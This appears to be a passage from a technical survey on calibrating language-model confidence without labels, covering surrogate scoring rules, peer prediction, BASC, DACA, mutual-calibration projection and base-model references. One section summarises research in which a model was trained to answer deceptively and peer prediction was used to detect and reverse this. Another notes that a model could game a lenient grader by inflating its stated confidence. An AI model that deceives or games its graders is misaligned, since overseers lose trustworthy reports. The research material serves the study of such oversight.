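We can correct a proper scoring rule for label noise in a similar way. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, set out to design a score that uses a noisy label but has the same expected value as an ordinary score computed with the true label.

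For a given stated confidence, let S₁ be the ordinary score if the answer is right and S₀ the score if it is wrong. Let R₁ be the new score if the grader accepts the answer and R₀ the score if the grader rejects it. The expected new score has to equal S₁ for a right answer and S₀ for a wrong one:

(1 − e₁)R₁ + e₁R₀ = S₁,

e₀R₁ + (1 − e₀)R₀ = S₀.

Solving these two equations gives the surrogate scoring rule:

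R₁ = ((1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀) / (1 − e₀ − e₁),

R₀ = ((1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁) / (1 − e₀ − e₁).

Suppose a model states 90%, so its Brier score is 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. With the same grader as before, the surrogate score is −0.043 for an accepted answer and 1.023 for a rejected one. These scores are meaningful only as an average, since no real Brier score can be below 0 or above 1. If 60% of the answers are right, the true Brier score is 0.33. The surrogate scores also average 0.33, while treating the grader's labels as correct gives 0.29.

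The surrogate rule also restores the incentive to state confidence honestly. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the grader has a 65% chance of accepting it, so an ordinary Brier score based on the grader's labels is best on average when the stated confidence is 65%. The surrogate score is best on average at 60%, because its expected value equals that of the Brier score with true labels.

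This works only if the assumed error rates are correct. If the grader accepts 40% of wrong answers and we assume 20%, a model gets the best surrogate score on average by stating 71% confidence in an answer that has a 60% chance of being right. Training on such a score would make the model overconfident. The incentive can also fail if the grader sees the stated confidence and is more lenient when it is high. A model could then change the grader's error rate by changing the confidence it states, so honest reporting might not get the best score.

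### Peer prediction

When no grader is available, another option is to compare respondents with one another. Peer prediction methods reward people for reports that help predict other people's reports. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the original mechanism, which Miller and colleagues published in 2005.

Suppose that reviewers privately find a product good or bad. If one reviewer finds it good, there is a 70% chance that another also finds it good. If the first finds it bad, that chance is 40%. The mechanism converts each report into the corresponding forecast of another reviewer's report and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. If the others are honest, a reviewer who likes the product expects a Brier score of 0.21 for reporting "good" and 0.30 for reporting "bad". Lower is better, so the reviewer should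 report honestly.

Whoever runs the mechanism needs these probabilities in advance, which is a serious obstacle in practice. Honest reporting is also only one of the stable outcomes. If everyone always reports "good", each reviewer gets a Brier score of 0.09, which is better than the honest score. Liu and Chen cite experiments in which people settled on dishonest strategies more often than honest ones. Some later mechanisms give honest reporting the highest expected reward among the stable outcomes.

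Language models can estimate the missing probabilities, because they can calculate how likely one text is to follow another. Lu, Xu and colleagues used this method to score written reviews, but warn that it may reward superficial similarities such as a shared writing style. One of their mechanisms therefore rewards a review only for what it adds to a summary of the item being reviewed.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models' own answers. A separate model, which they call the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer Aₜ before and after reading another participant's answer Aₛ. The score for Aₛ is

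ln P(Aₜ given Aₛ) − ln P(Aₜ),

added up over all pairs of participants and all experts. An answer gets a high score if it makes other answers easier to predict.

Honest answering is provably a stable outcome with the highest expected reward if all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers are related. If their beliefs differ, the result still holds approximately when the group of models is large and varied. The theorems cover one participant deceiving on its own, but not participants who coordinate their lies.

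In the main experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give deceptive answers. They then tried to undo this by training it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over answers with low ones, without using any correct answers. Although the expert had only 135 million parameters, this training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge. In separate tests, ordinary judges did worse than chance at identifying deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times larger than the expert.

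These results are impressive for detecting deception, but they do not measure calibration, because the method scores answers without comparing stated confidence with how often the model is right. The scores are also relative, so they can rank models but not show how often any of them is right.

A high score does not prove that an answer is correct. Many people wrongly think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose the expert gives a 30% chance that another model will answer "Philadelphia", and raises this to 60% after reading the same answer from the first model. The first model gets a score of ln(0.6/0.3), or about 0.69, for a wrong answer. That answer may still be an honest report of the model's belief.

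If another model's answer served as the label, a proper score would reward stated confidence that matches the rate of agreement between models rather than the rate of correct answers. Suppose other models agree with a model's answers 90% of the time, but only 60% of those answers are right. The model would get the best expected score by stating 90% confidence, which is 30 points too high.

Liu and Chen's method treats a peer's answer as a noisy label and applies the surrogate scoring rule. It estimates the label's error rates from many people's answers to many questions, together with one fact about the whole set of questions, such as whether "yes" or "no" is more often correct. On data from a human forecasting competition, the resulting scores were close to the participants' true Brier scores.

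The method assumes that people make mistakes independently and at the same rate on every question. Language models trained on similar text may well violate the first assumption. If two independent graders each accept 20% of wrong answers, both will accept a given wrong answer only 4% of the time. If they make identical mistakes, that figure rises to 20%, and an estimate that assumes independence will count much of their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

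## Can confidence be recalibrated without any labelled answers?

Fitting a recalibration map normally requires labels showing whether each answer in the calibration set is correct. Some recent methods replace these labels with a substitute that researchers can collect for any question, either how often the model agrees with itself or the probabilities of a second model. Unlabelled answers alone cannot determine accuracy, so each method has to assume something about how closely its substitute follows correctness. In nearly all the tests, researchers corrected token probabilities or scores learned from a model's activations, and used stated confidence only as a baseline.

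### Two answers per question

Models usually repeat their right answers more consistently than their wrong ones, so self-consistency can stand in for a label. But measuring it precisely takes many samples, since even 100 per question can leave a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) introduce Binary Agreement for Self-consistency Calibration (BASC), which needs only two samples per question.

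Let S be the self-consistency of the model's first answer to a question. The model answers the question again, and we set B to 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they do not. A single B is weak evidence about S, but its expected value is exactly S. If U is any score computed from the first answer, such as its token probability, then

E[B | U] = E[S | U].

Suppose a model answers 100 questions twice. Its first answers all have a token probability of 0.9, and its second answer agrees with the first on 72 questions. The average self-consistency at that score is about 72%. The model might repeat itself 72% of the time on every question, or always on some questions and never on others. We cannot tell which, but we need only the average to build a recalibration map.

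The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample two answers to each calibration question and record whether they agree.
2. Compute the score of the first answer.
3. Fit isotonic regression to the scores and the agreements, just as one would fit it to labels.
4. For a new question, sample one answer, compute its score and apply the map.

For mathematics, two answers agree if they match exactly. For factual questions, a small separate model checks whether each answer implies the other.

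Zollo and colleagues tried two kinds of score. One was the token probability of the whole response, and the other was learned by a logistic regression that predicts agreement from the model's activations at the end of its response. Training the regression uses half of the calibration questions, leaving the other half to fit the map. The learned score worked about equally well with activations from a separate small model that read the question and the response, so the method does not require access to the internals of the model being corrected.

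### What the guarantee covers

BASC comes with a guarantee about self-consistency. With n calibration questions, the average gap between the corrected confidence and self-consistency is, with high probability, at most a constant times

n^(−1/6) · √(ln n).

The guarantee holds for any score, even a useless one, and does not require self-consistency to rise with the score. It assumes that new questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions. The bound shrinks very slowly. Halving it takes more than 64 times as many calibration questions, and with 400 questions the expression is still 0.90 before multiplying by the constant. The guarantee therefore shows that the method works given enough calibration questions, but, as Zollo and colleagues acknowledge, it offers little practical assurance at the sample sizes they used.

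A user cares about correctness, not self-consistency. For answers with a corrected confidence of c, let a be their accuracy and s their average self-consistency. Then

|a − c| ≤ |s − c| + |a − s|.

More unlabelled questions reduce the first term on the right but not the second, which is the difference between how often the model repeats an answer and how often that answer is correct. Measuring that difference requires labels.

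### Results for reasoning models

Zollo and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems and six of them on three sets of factual questions, for a total of 36 combinations. Each combination had 400 calibration questions and 600 test questions. The table shows averages, with ECE also split by question type.

| Method | ECE | ECE, mathematics | ECE, factual | Brier score | AUROC |
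|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.135 | 0.401 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Token probability | 0.197 | 0.102 | 0.293 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| BASC, token probability | 0.069 | 0.045 | 0.094 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| BASC, learned score | 0.083 | 0.046 | 0.119 | 0.162 | 0.685 |
| Agreement with 100 samples | 0.090 | 0.037 | 0.144 | 0.125 | 0.836 |
| Learned score and map, with labels | 0.051 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.147 | 0.732 |

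BASC removed about two thirds of the calibration error of token probabilities. Labels would have improved the result only slightly on mathematics, but clearly on factual questions, because self-consistency predicted correctness less well there.

The comparison with stated confidence is limited because Zollo and colleagues chose the best of ten prompts for eliciting it but did not correct the resulting numbers. BASC accepts any score, so it could also be applied to stated confidence. They did not try this, so we do not know how much of stated confidence's error of 0.268 BASC would remove. Even if the error fell, a monotone map would leave the AUROC close to 0.635.

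BASC also had a lower ECE than the 100-sample agreement it is meant to predict, but the 100-sample agreement had a much better Brier score and AUROC. BASC's scores are less informative, so it gives similar confidence to answers that the model repeats too often and answers that it repeats too rarely, and their errors probably cancel in the ECE.

The corrected token probabilities did not always transfer to new questions. When Zollo and colleagues fitted the map on one set of mathematics problems and tested it on the other, the corrected probabilities had an average ECE of 0.140, worse than the 0.101 for the uncorrected probabilities and the 0.095 for the learned score. A map fitted to agreement can be as specific to its calibration set as one fitted to labels.

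### When a model repeats its mistakes

Suppose a model gives the same answer each time it is asked a given question, and 60% of its answers are right. Every pair of samples agrees, so every B is 1 and the map returns 100% for every answer. The corrected confidence matches self-consistency exactly, but the ECE is 0.40. Collecting more unlabelled questions would make us more certain of this correction without reducing the error.

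Real models repeat the same error across samples often enough to matter. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that these errors stay as frequent, or become more frequent, as models get larger. Larger models therefore do not necessarily make self-consistency a safer substitute for labels.

On questions with several right answers, BASC errs in the other direction, because two right answers can disagree.

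Sampling from several models instead of one helps only if they make different mistakes. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) combined the answers of several language models and estimated how much weight to give each model, without labels. The combination was 76.9% accurate, better than the best single model, but its average confidence was 99.1% and its ECE was 0.223. The models agreed on wrong answers more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

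### Training a model to state its own consistency

BASC produces a corrected number outside the model. The model could instead be trained to state that number itself, which would give users the benefit of repeated sampling in a single reply. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried this with Gemma 3 4B in a preregistered study and got a negative result.

Cacioli sampled ten answers from a model to each of 2,000 trivia questions. The target confidence ranged from 5% if none was right to 95% if all were. Cacioli planned to keep only questions on which the model's most frequent answer was right, so that training would not teach it false answers. After training, the AUROC of the model's stated confidence on new trivia questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%.

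The filter explains much of the failure. It removed 893 questions, most of which had a target of 5%, and nearly all of the remaining targets were high. The model could fit them by stating 95% every time.

In an unplanned second experiment, Cacioli put those questions back. The AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at chance. But the model now almost always stated either 5% or 95%. Its answers were right 22.3% of the time at 5% and 77.1% of the time at 95%, which implies an ECE of about 0.18. A recalibration map could easily correct those two values. The loss of accuracy, 7.5 percentage points this time, is a more serious problem.

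This training did use labels, because its targets counted right answers, even though the paper's title refers to self-consistency. Using labels also explains why the ten-sample signal had an AUROC of 0.999 on the test questions. Zollo and colleagues measured agreement without labels, and their AUROC reached only 0.836 with 100 samples.

Training without labels would probably be harder, because the samples can agree on a wrong answer. None of the ten samples was right on 729 of the 2,000 questions, and the training taught the model to state 5% confidence on these. Without labels, the target would have been 95% for any of these questions on which all ten samples gave the same wrong answer. Nobody has yet shown that a model can learn to state well-calibrated confidence from agreement alone.

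### Why a base model might be a good reference

Post-training may be part of the reason self-consistency can fail to match accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues compared base models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters with their post-trained versions on four sets of questions, using self-consistency as the measure of confidence. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated. Post-trained models often were not, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

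Their explanation starts from how base models learn. Suppose a base model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on some group of questions, but this answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could predict its training text better by moving a little probability away from that answer on all those questions. Training should already have made such an easy improvement.

But the model can make this adjustment only if it can estimate, before writing anything, how likely it is to end up with each answer. This is plausible for a question about the capital of France, but for a long calculation the model may be unable to make that estimate until it has done the reasoning. Nakkiran and colleagues prove parts of this argument and offer the rest as a conjecture that their experiments support.

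A base model is usually less accurate than the assistant built from it, but it can serve as a reference model if its confidence is better calibrated. The methods below use it in different ways.

### Mutual calibration

Kong and colleagues ask what we can conclude about a model by comparing it with a calibrated reference when we have no outcomes. Two forecasters are mutually calibrated if some pattern of outcomes would make both of them calibrated. If no such pattern exists and the reference is calibrated, the model is not calibrated.

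In their example, a model forecasts whether an investment will double in value. It states 10% for half of the cases and 70% for the other half, while the reference states 50% for every case. The model is calibrated only if 40% of the investments double, and the reference only if 50% do, so they cannot both be calibrated.

The next step is to find every correction that is compatible with the reference. Let a and b be the true rates in groups A and B. Since half of all the investments double,

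(a + b) / 2 = 0.5, so a + b = 1.

Any pair of rates between 0 and 1 that satisfies this equation is possible, such as 0% and 100%, or 50% and 50%. Kong and colleagues call the set of all such pairs the reference-compatible set. It contains the true pair, but we do not know which one that is.

The method then projects the model's numbers onto this set, which means replacing them with the closest compatible pair. For the Brier score, the closest pair is the one that minimises

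½(a − 0.1)² + ½(b − 0.7)².

The model's two numbers add up to 80%, so they need to rise by 20 percentage points in total. Splitting the increase evenly changes them least, which gives 20% and 80%.

This correction improves the Brier score by the same amount wherever the true rates lie in the set.

| True rates in groups A and B | Brier score, 10% and 70% | Brier score, 20% and 80% |
|---|---|---|
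| 0% and 100% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 10% and 90% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 20% and 80% | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.35 | 0.34 |

In the second row, the model's 10% was exactly right for group A, and the correction made it worse. The larger improvement in group B outweighed this.

The general proof is geometric. The compatible set is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Moving from a point outside a convex set to the nearest point in it brings us closer to every point in the set, including the unknown true rates. The improvement is at least the squared distance we move, which here is ½(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.01. Other proper scores need a matching measure of distance, but the argument is the same.

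Kong and colleagues also prove that a guaranteed improvement is possible only if the two forecasters contradict each other. Suppose the model had stated 30% and 70%. These average 50%, so the method would not change them. But the true rates could be 70% and 30%, making the model wrong by 40 percentage points in both groups.

The guarantee also depends on the reference. If only a fraction r of the investments double, instead of half, raising both forecasts by 10 points changes the Brier score for the better by

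0.2(r − 0.4) − 0.01.

This is 0.01 when r is 50%, zero when r is 45% and negative below that. The reference can therefore be wrong by up to five points in this direction before the correction does harm. Kong and colleagues derive a similar general bound, in which the guaranteed improvement falls as the reference's calibration error rises.

### Matching the temperature of a base model

A simpler approach is to fit an ordinary temperature, with the base model's probabilities in place of labels. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, do this for multiple-choice questions. If p_k is the probability that the base model gives to option k, and q_k the post-trained model's probability after temperature scaling, they minimise the average of

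Σ p_k ln(p_k / q_k).

They found that fitting the temperature on every question made the post-trained model underconfident, because the two models often choose different options. Suppose there are two options, and the base model gives 40% to the one the post-trained model prefers. No temperature can bring the post-trained model's confidence in its choice below 50%, so the fit raises the temperature towards infinity to get as close to 40% as possible. But the 40% comes from a weaker model that prefers the other option, and the post-trained model may well be right.

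Their method, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), therefore uses only questions on which the two models agree. Across the 57 MMLU exam subjects, it lowered average ECE from 0.164 to 0.084 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.237 to 0.086 for Gemma 3 12B. Temperature scaling with labels reached 0.087 and 0.097. Labels probably did not help more because the labelled sets for individual subjects were small. A base model's probability also varies less by chance than a label that can only be 0 or 1.

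DACA can use the base version of a different model as its reference. With Gemma 3 12B's base model, it reduced GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions from 0.212 to 0.070. It needs the probabilities of the answer options, so it cannot work from a chatbot's text alone. For open-ended questions, Luo, Wang and colleagues used the probability that a model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether its own answer is correct.

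Selecting the questions on which the models agree has a side effect. Suppose that a base model is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence. A stronger model chooses the same answer 95% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. Among the answers on which they agree, the accuracy is

0.665 / (0.665 + 0.12) = 85%.

The base model's confidence is then 15 points too low for these answers. DACA applies the same temperature to the questions on which the models disagree. The stronger model is probably right less often on those questions, so the two errors may partly cancel. Whether they do can only be settled by testing, and the result may differ for each pair of models.

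Dropping the questions on which the base and post-trained models disagree also discards a lot of data. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that the models in a typical pair disagreed on 28.9% of medical questions and 46.7% of mathematics questions. Its method keeps these questions but gives them less weight. If the base model gives 40% to its own choice and 30% to the post-trained model's choice, its relative support for the latter is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. The method multiplies this by the average relative support from other base models of similar size. If that average is 0.8, the question gets 0.6 times the weight of a question on which the two models agree.

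On the medical questions, this lowered the average ECE over 12 models from 0.067 with DACA to 0.051. *DiCal* (2026) reports a larger gain for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, from 0.078 with DACA to 0.029. Both worked with probabilities over fixed options.

### How the projection compares

Kong and colleagues compared their projection with DACA and with labelled temperature scaling. They used the probabilities of the answer letters, rounded to the nearest percentage point, and chose the correction that was closest under Damani and colleagues' joint score for an answer and its confidence. Each base model was the reference for its own post-trained version. The table shows the ECE on MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of MMLU questions.

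| Model | Base model | Post-trained | Projection | DACA | Temperature, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.035 | 0.099 | 0.043 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.134 | 0.045 | 0.036 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.022 | 0.091 | 0.045 |

The projection had a lower ECE than labelled temperature scaling for two of the three models, but its Brier scores were less favourable. For Qwen3-8B, the Brier scores were 0.124 for the projection, 0.123 for DACA and 0.114 for labelled temperature scaling. So although the projection had a much lower ECE than DACA, its confidence was no more useful overall. The projection compared best with labelled temperature scaling on Ministral-3-8B, where both had a Brier score of 0.148.

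LLaMA-3.1-8B did much worse with the projection than with DACA, even though its base model was the best calibrated of the three. Kong and colleagues note that this base model gave low confidence to unusually many answers. Calibrated but vague probabilities may not contradict an overconfident model enough to force a large correction. Suppose the reference gives option A a 35% chance on each of 100 questions, and the post-trained model chooses A with near certainty on 35 of them. The two models do not contradict each other, because A could be the right answer on exactly those 35 questions.

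DACA can correct more in such a case because it makes the stronger assumption that the base model's probability is the right target for each question on which the models agree. The projection only rules out numbers that could not be right if the reference is calibrated. This makes the projection safer when DACA's assumption is doubtful, but it may leave much of the overconfidence in place.

The projection uses information from the base model. When Kong and colleagues replaced that model with one that gave every option the same probability, the reduction in ECE was much smaller. Once learned, the correction needed only the post-trained model's answer and confidence. They warn that the calculation may become too large for open-ended questions, which have no short list of possible answers.

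### Letting the base model score the answer

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the use of base models to free-form answers. The post-trained model writes an answer, and the confidence is the average probability that the base model assigns to the answer's tokens, given the question. Unlike adjusting a temperature, this can change how answers rank by confidence.

Running the base model as well for every answer takes time, so Tan, Yang and colleagues also trained a linear function that estimates the base model's final activations from the post-trained model's. The base model's output layer then converts the estimated activations into probabilities. Training needs questions and the model's own answers, but no labels.

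They tested three post-trained models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters each on five sets of questions. The average ECE was 0.370 for the post-trained models' token probabilities and 0.287 for their stated confidence. It was 0.164 when the base model scored the answers and 0.186 with the linear function. Temperature scaling with labels gave about 0.087.

The base models' calibration varied between question sets. Their scores had an ECE of 0.027 to 0.112 on TriviaQA, depending on the model, but 0.230 to 0.316 on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. The assumption that base models are well calibrated was therefore far from true for some ordinary factual questions, although their scores were still better than the original token probabilities.

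BaseCal clearly transferred better to new questions than temperature scaling with labels. When Tan, Yang and colleagues trained its linear function on one set of factual questions and tested it on another, the ECE hardly changed on average. With a temperature fitted to labels, the ECE worsened by 0.089, because the temperature had adapted to the model's accuracy on the first set.

### Reasoning models

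Zollo and colleagues tested long reasoning, which Tan, Yang and colleagues did not. They used five Qwen3 models and their base versions, and found that the base models' scores were poorly calibrated. They measured root-mean-square calibration error, which is never lower than ECE on the same bins.

| Source of confidence | Calibration error, range over five models | AUROC, range over five models |
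|---|---|---|
| Base model scores the final answer alone | 0.410–0.664 | 0.458–0.507 |
| Base model scores the reasoning and the answer | 0.221–0.325 | 0.344–0.434 |
| Agreement with 100 samples | 0.081–0.140 | 0.808–0.852 |

When the base model scored the whole response, every AUROC was below 0.5, so wrong answers tended to get higher scores than right ones. No recalibration map that rises with the score could reverse this order, so none could make the score useful.

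Using the final answers alone caused a different problem. On school mathematics, the calibration error was 0.807, although the reasoning models were right about 91% of the time, so the base models must have given very low probabilities to answers that were mostly right. Without the reasoning, a base model would have to predict the result of a calculation it had not done.

This result is compatible with the tests on multiple-choice questions. The base version of Qwen3-8B had an ECE of only 0.031 when Kong and colleagues asked it to choose a letter. It was calibrated about its own short answers, but it was a poor judge of a long text by a more capable model. The work by Nakkiran and colleagues also supports this, since base models were no longer calibrated even on their own answers when they reasoned step by step.

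Applying BaseCal to a current reasoning model would therefore be risky. DACA and the projection might still work if the base model answers directly and the reasoning model's confidence refers to its final choice. But the reasoning model would often be much more accurate than the base model, so the base model's confidence would be too low a target. The published tests do not settle whether either method would work in this case. BASC is better supported by evidence for reasoning models, although it remains vulnerable to repeated mistakes.

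An earlier version of the same model can also be a reference. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) studied models that repeatedly train on text. After each round, it chose a new temperature without new labels by matching the entropy of the model's probabilities to that of the earlier version. In one run with an 8-billion-parameter model, the ECE was 0.247 with the old temperature, 0.057 with the label-free one and 0.059 with one fitted to new labels. This task is narrower than correcting an unfamiliar model, because the researchers knew how the model had changed.

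### Using a few labels to check the substitute

Kong and colleagues suggest using a small labelled set to check whether the reference is better calibrated than the model, even though their method does not use those labels to fit the correction. The same check would suit BASC. If a model repeats its answers 90% of the time on 100 questions but only 60% of the answers are right, the 30-point gap is much larger than the standard error of about 5 points. A 5-point gap would be too small to detect reliably.

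Anyone with 100 labels could also fit a Platt map to them directly, and in other tests that many were enough to remove most of a severe overconfidence. The label-free methods are more attractive when the labels have to cover many subjects, with only a handful for each. A researcher could then test the substitute on the labels from all the subjects together and use it to fit a separate correction for each subject. The pooled test could still miss errors that cancel between subjects, so the researcher would need enough labels to test the most important subjects separately.
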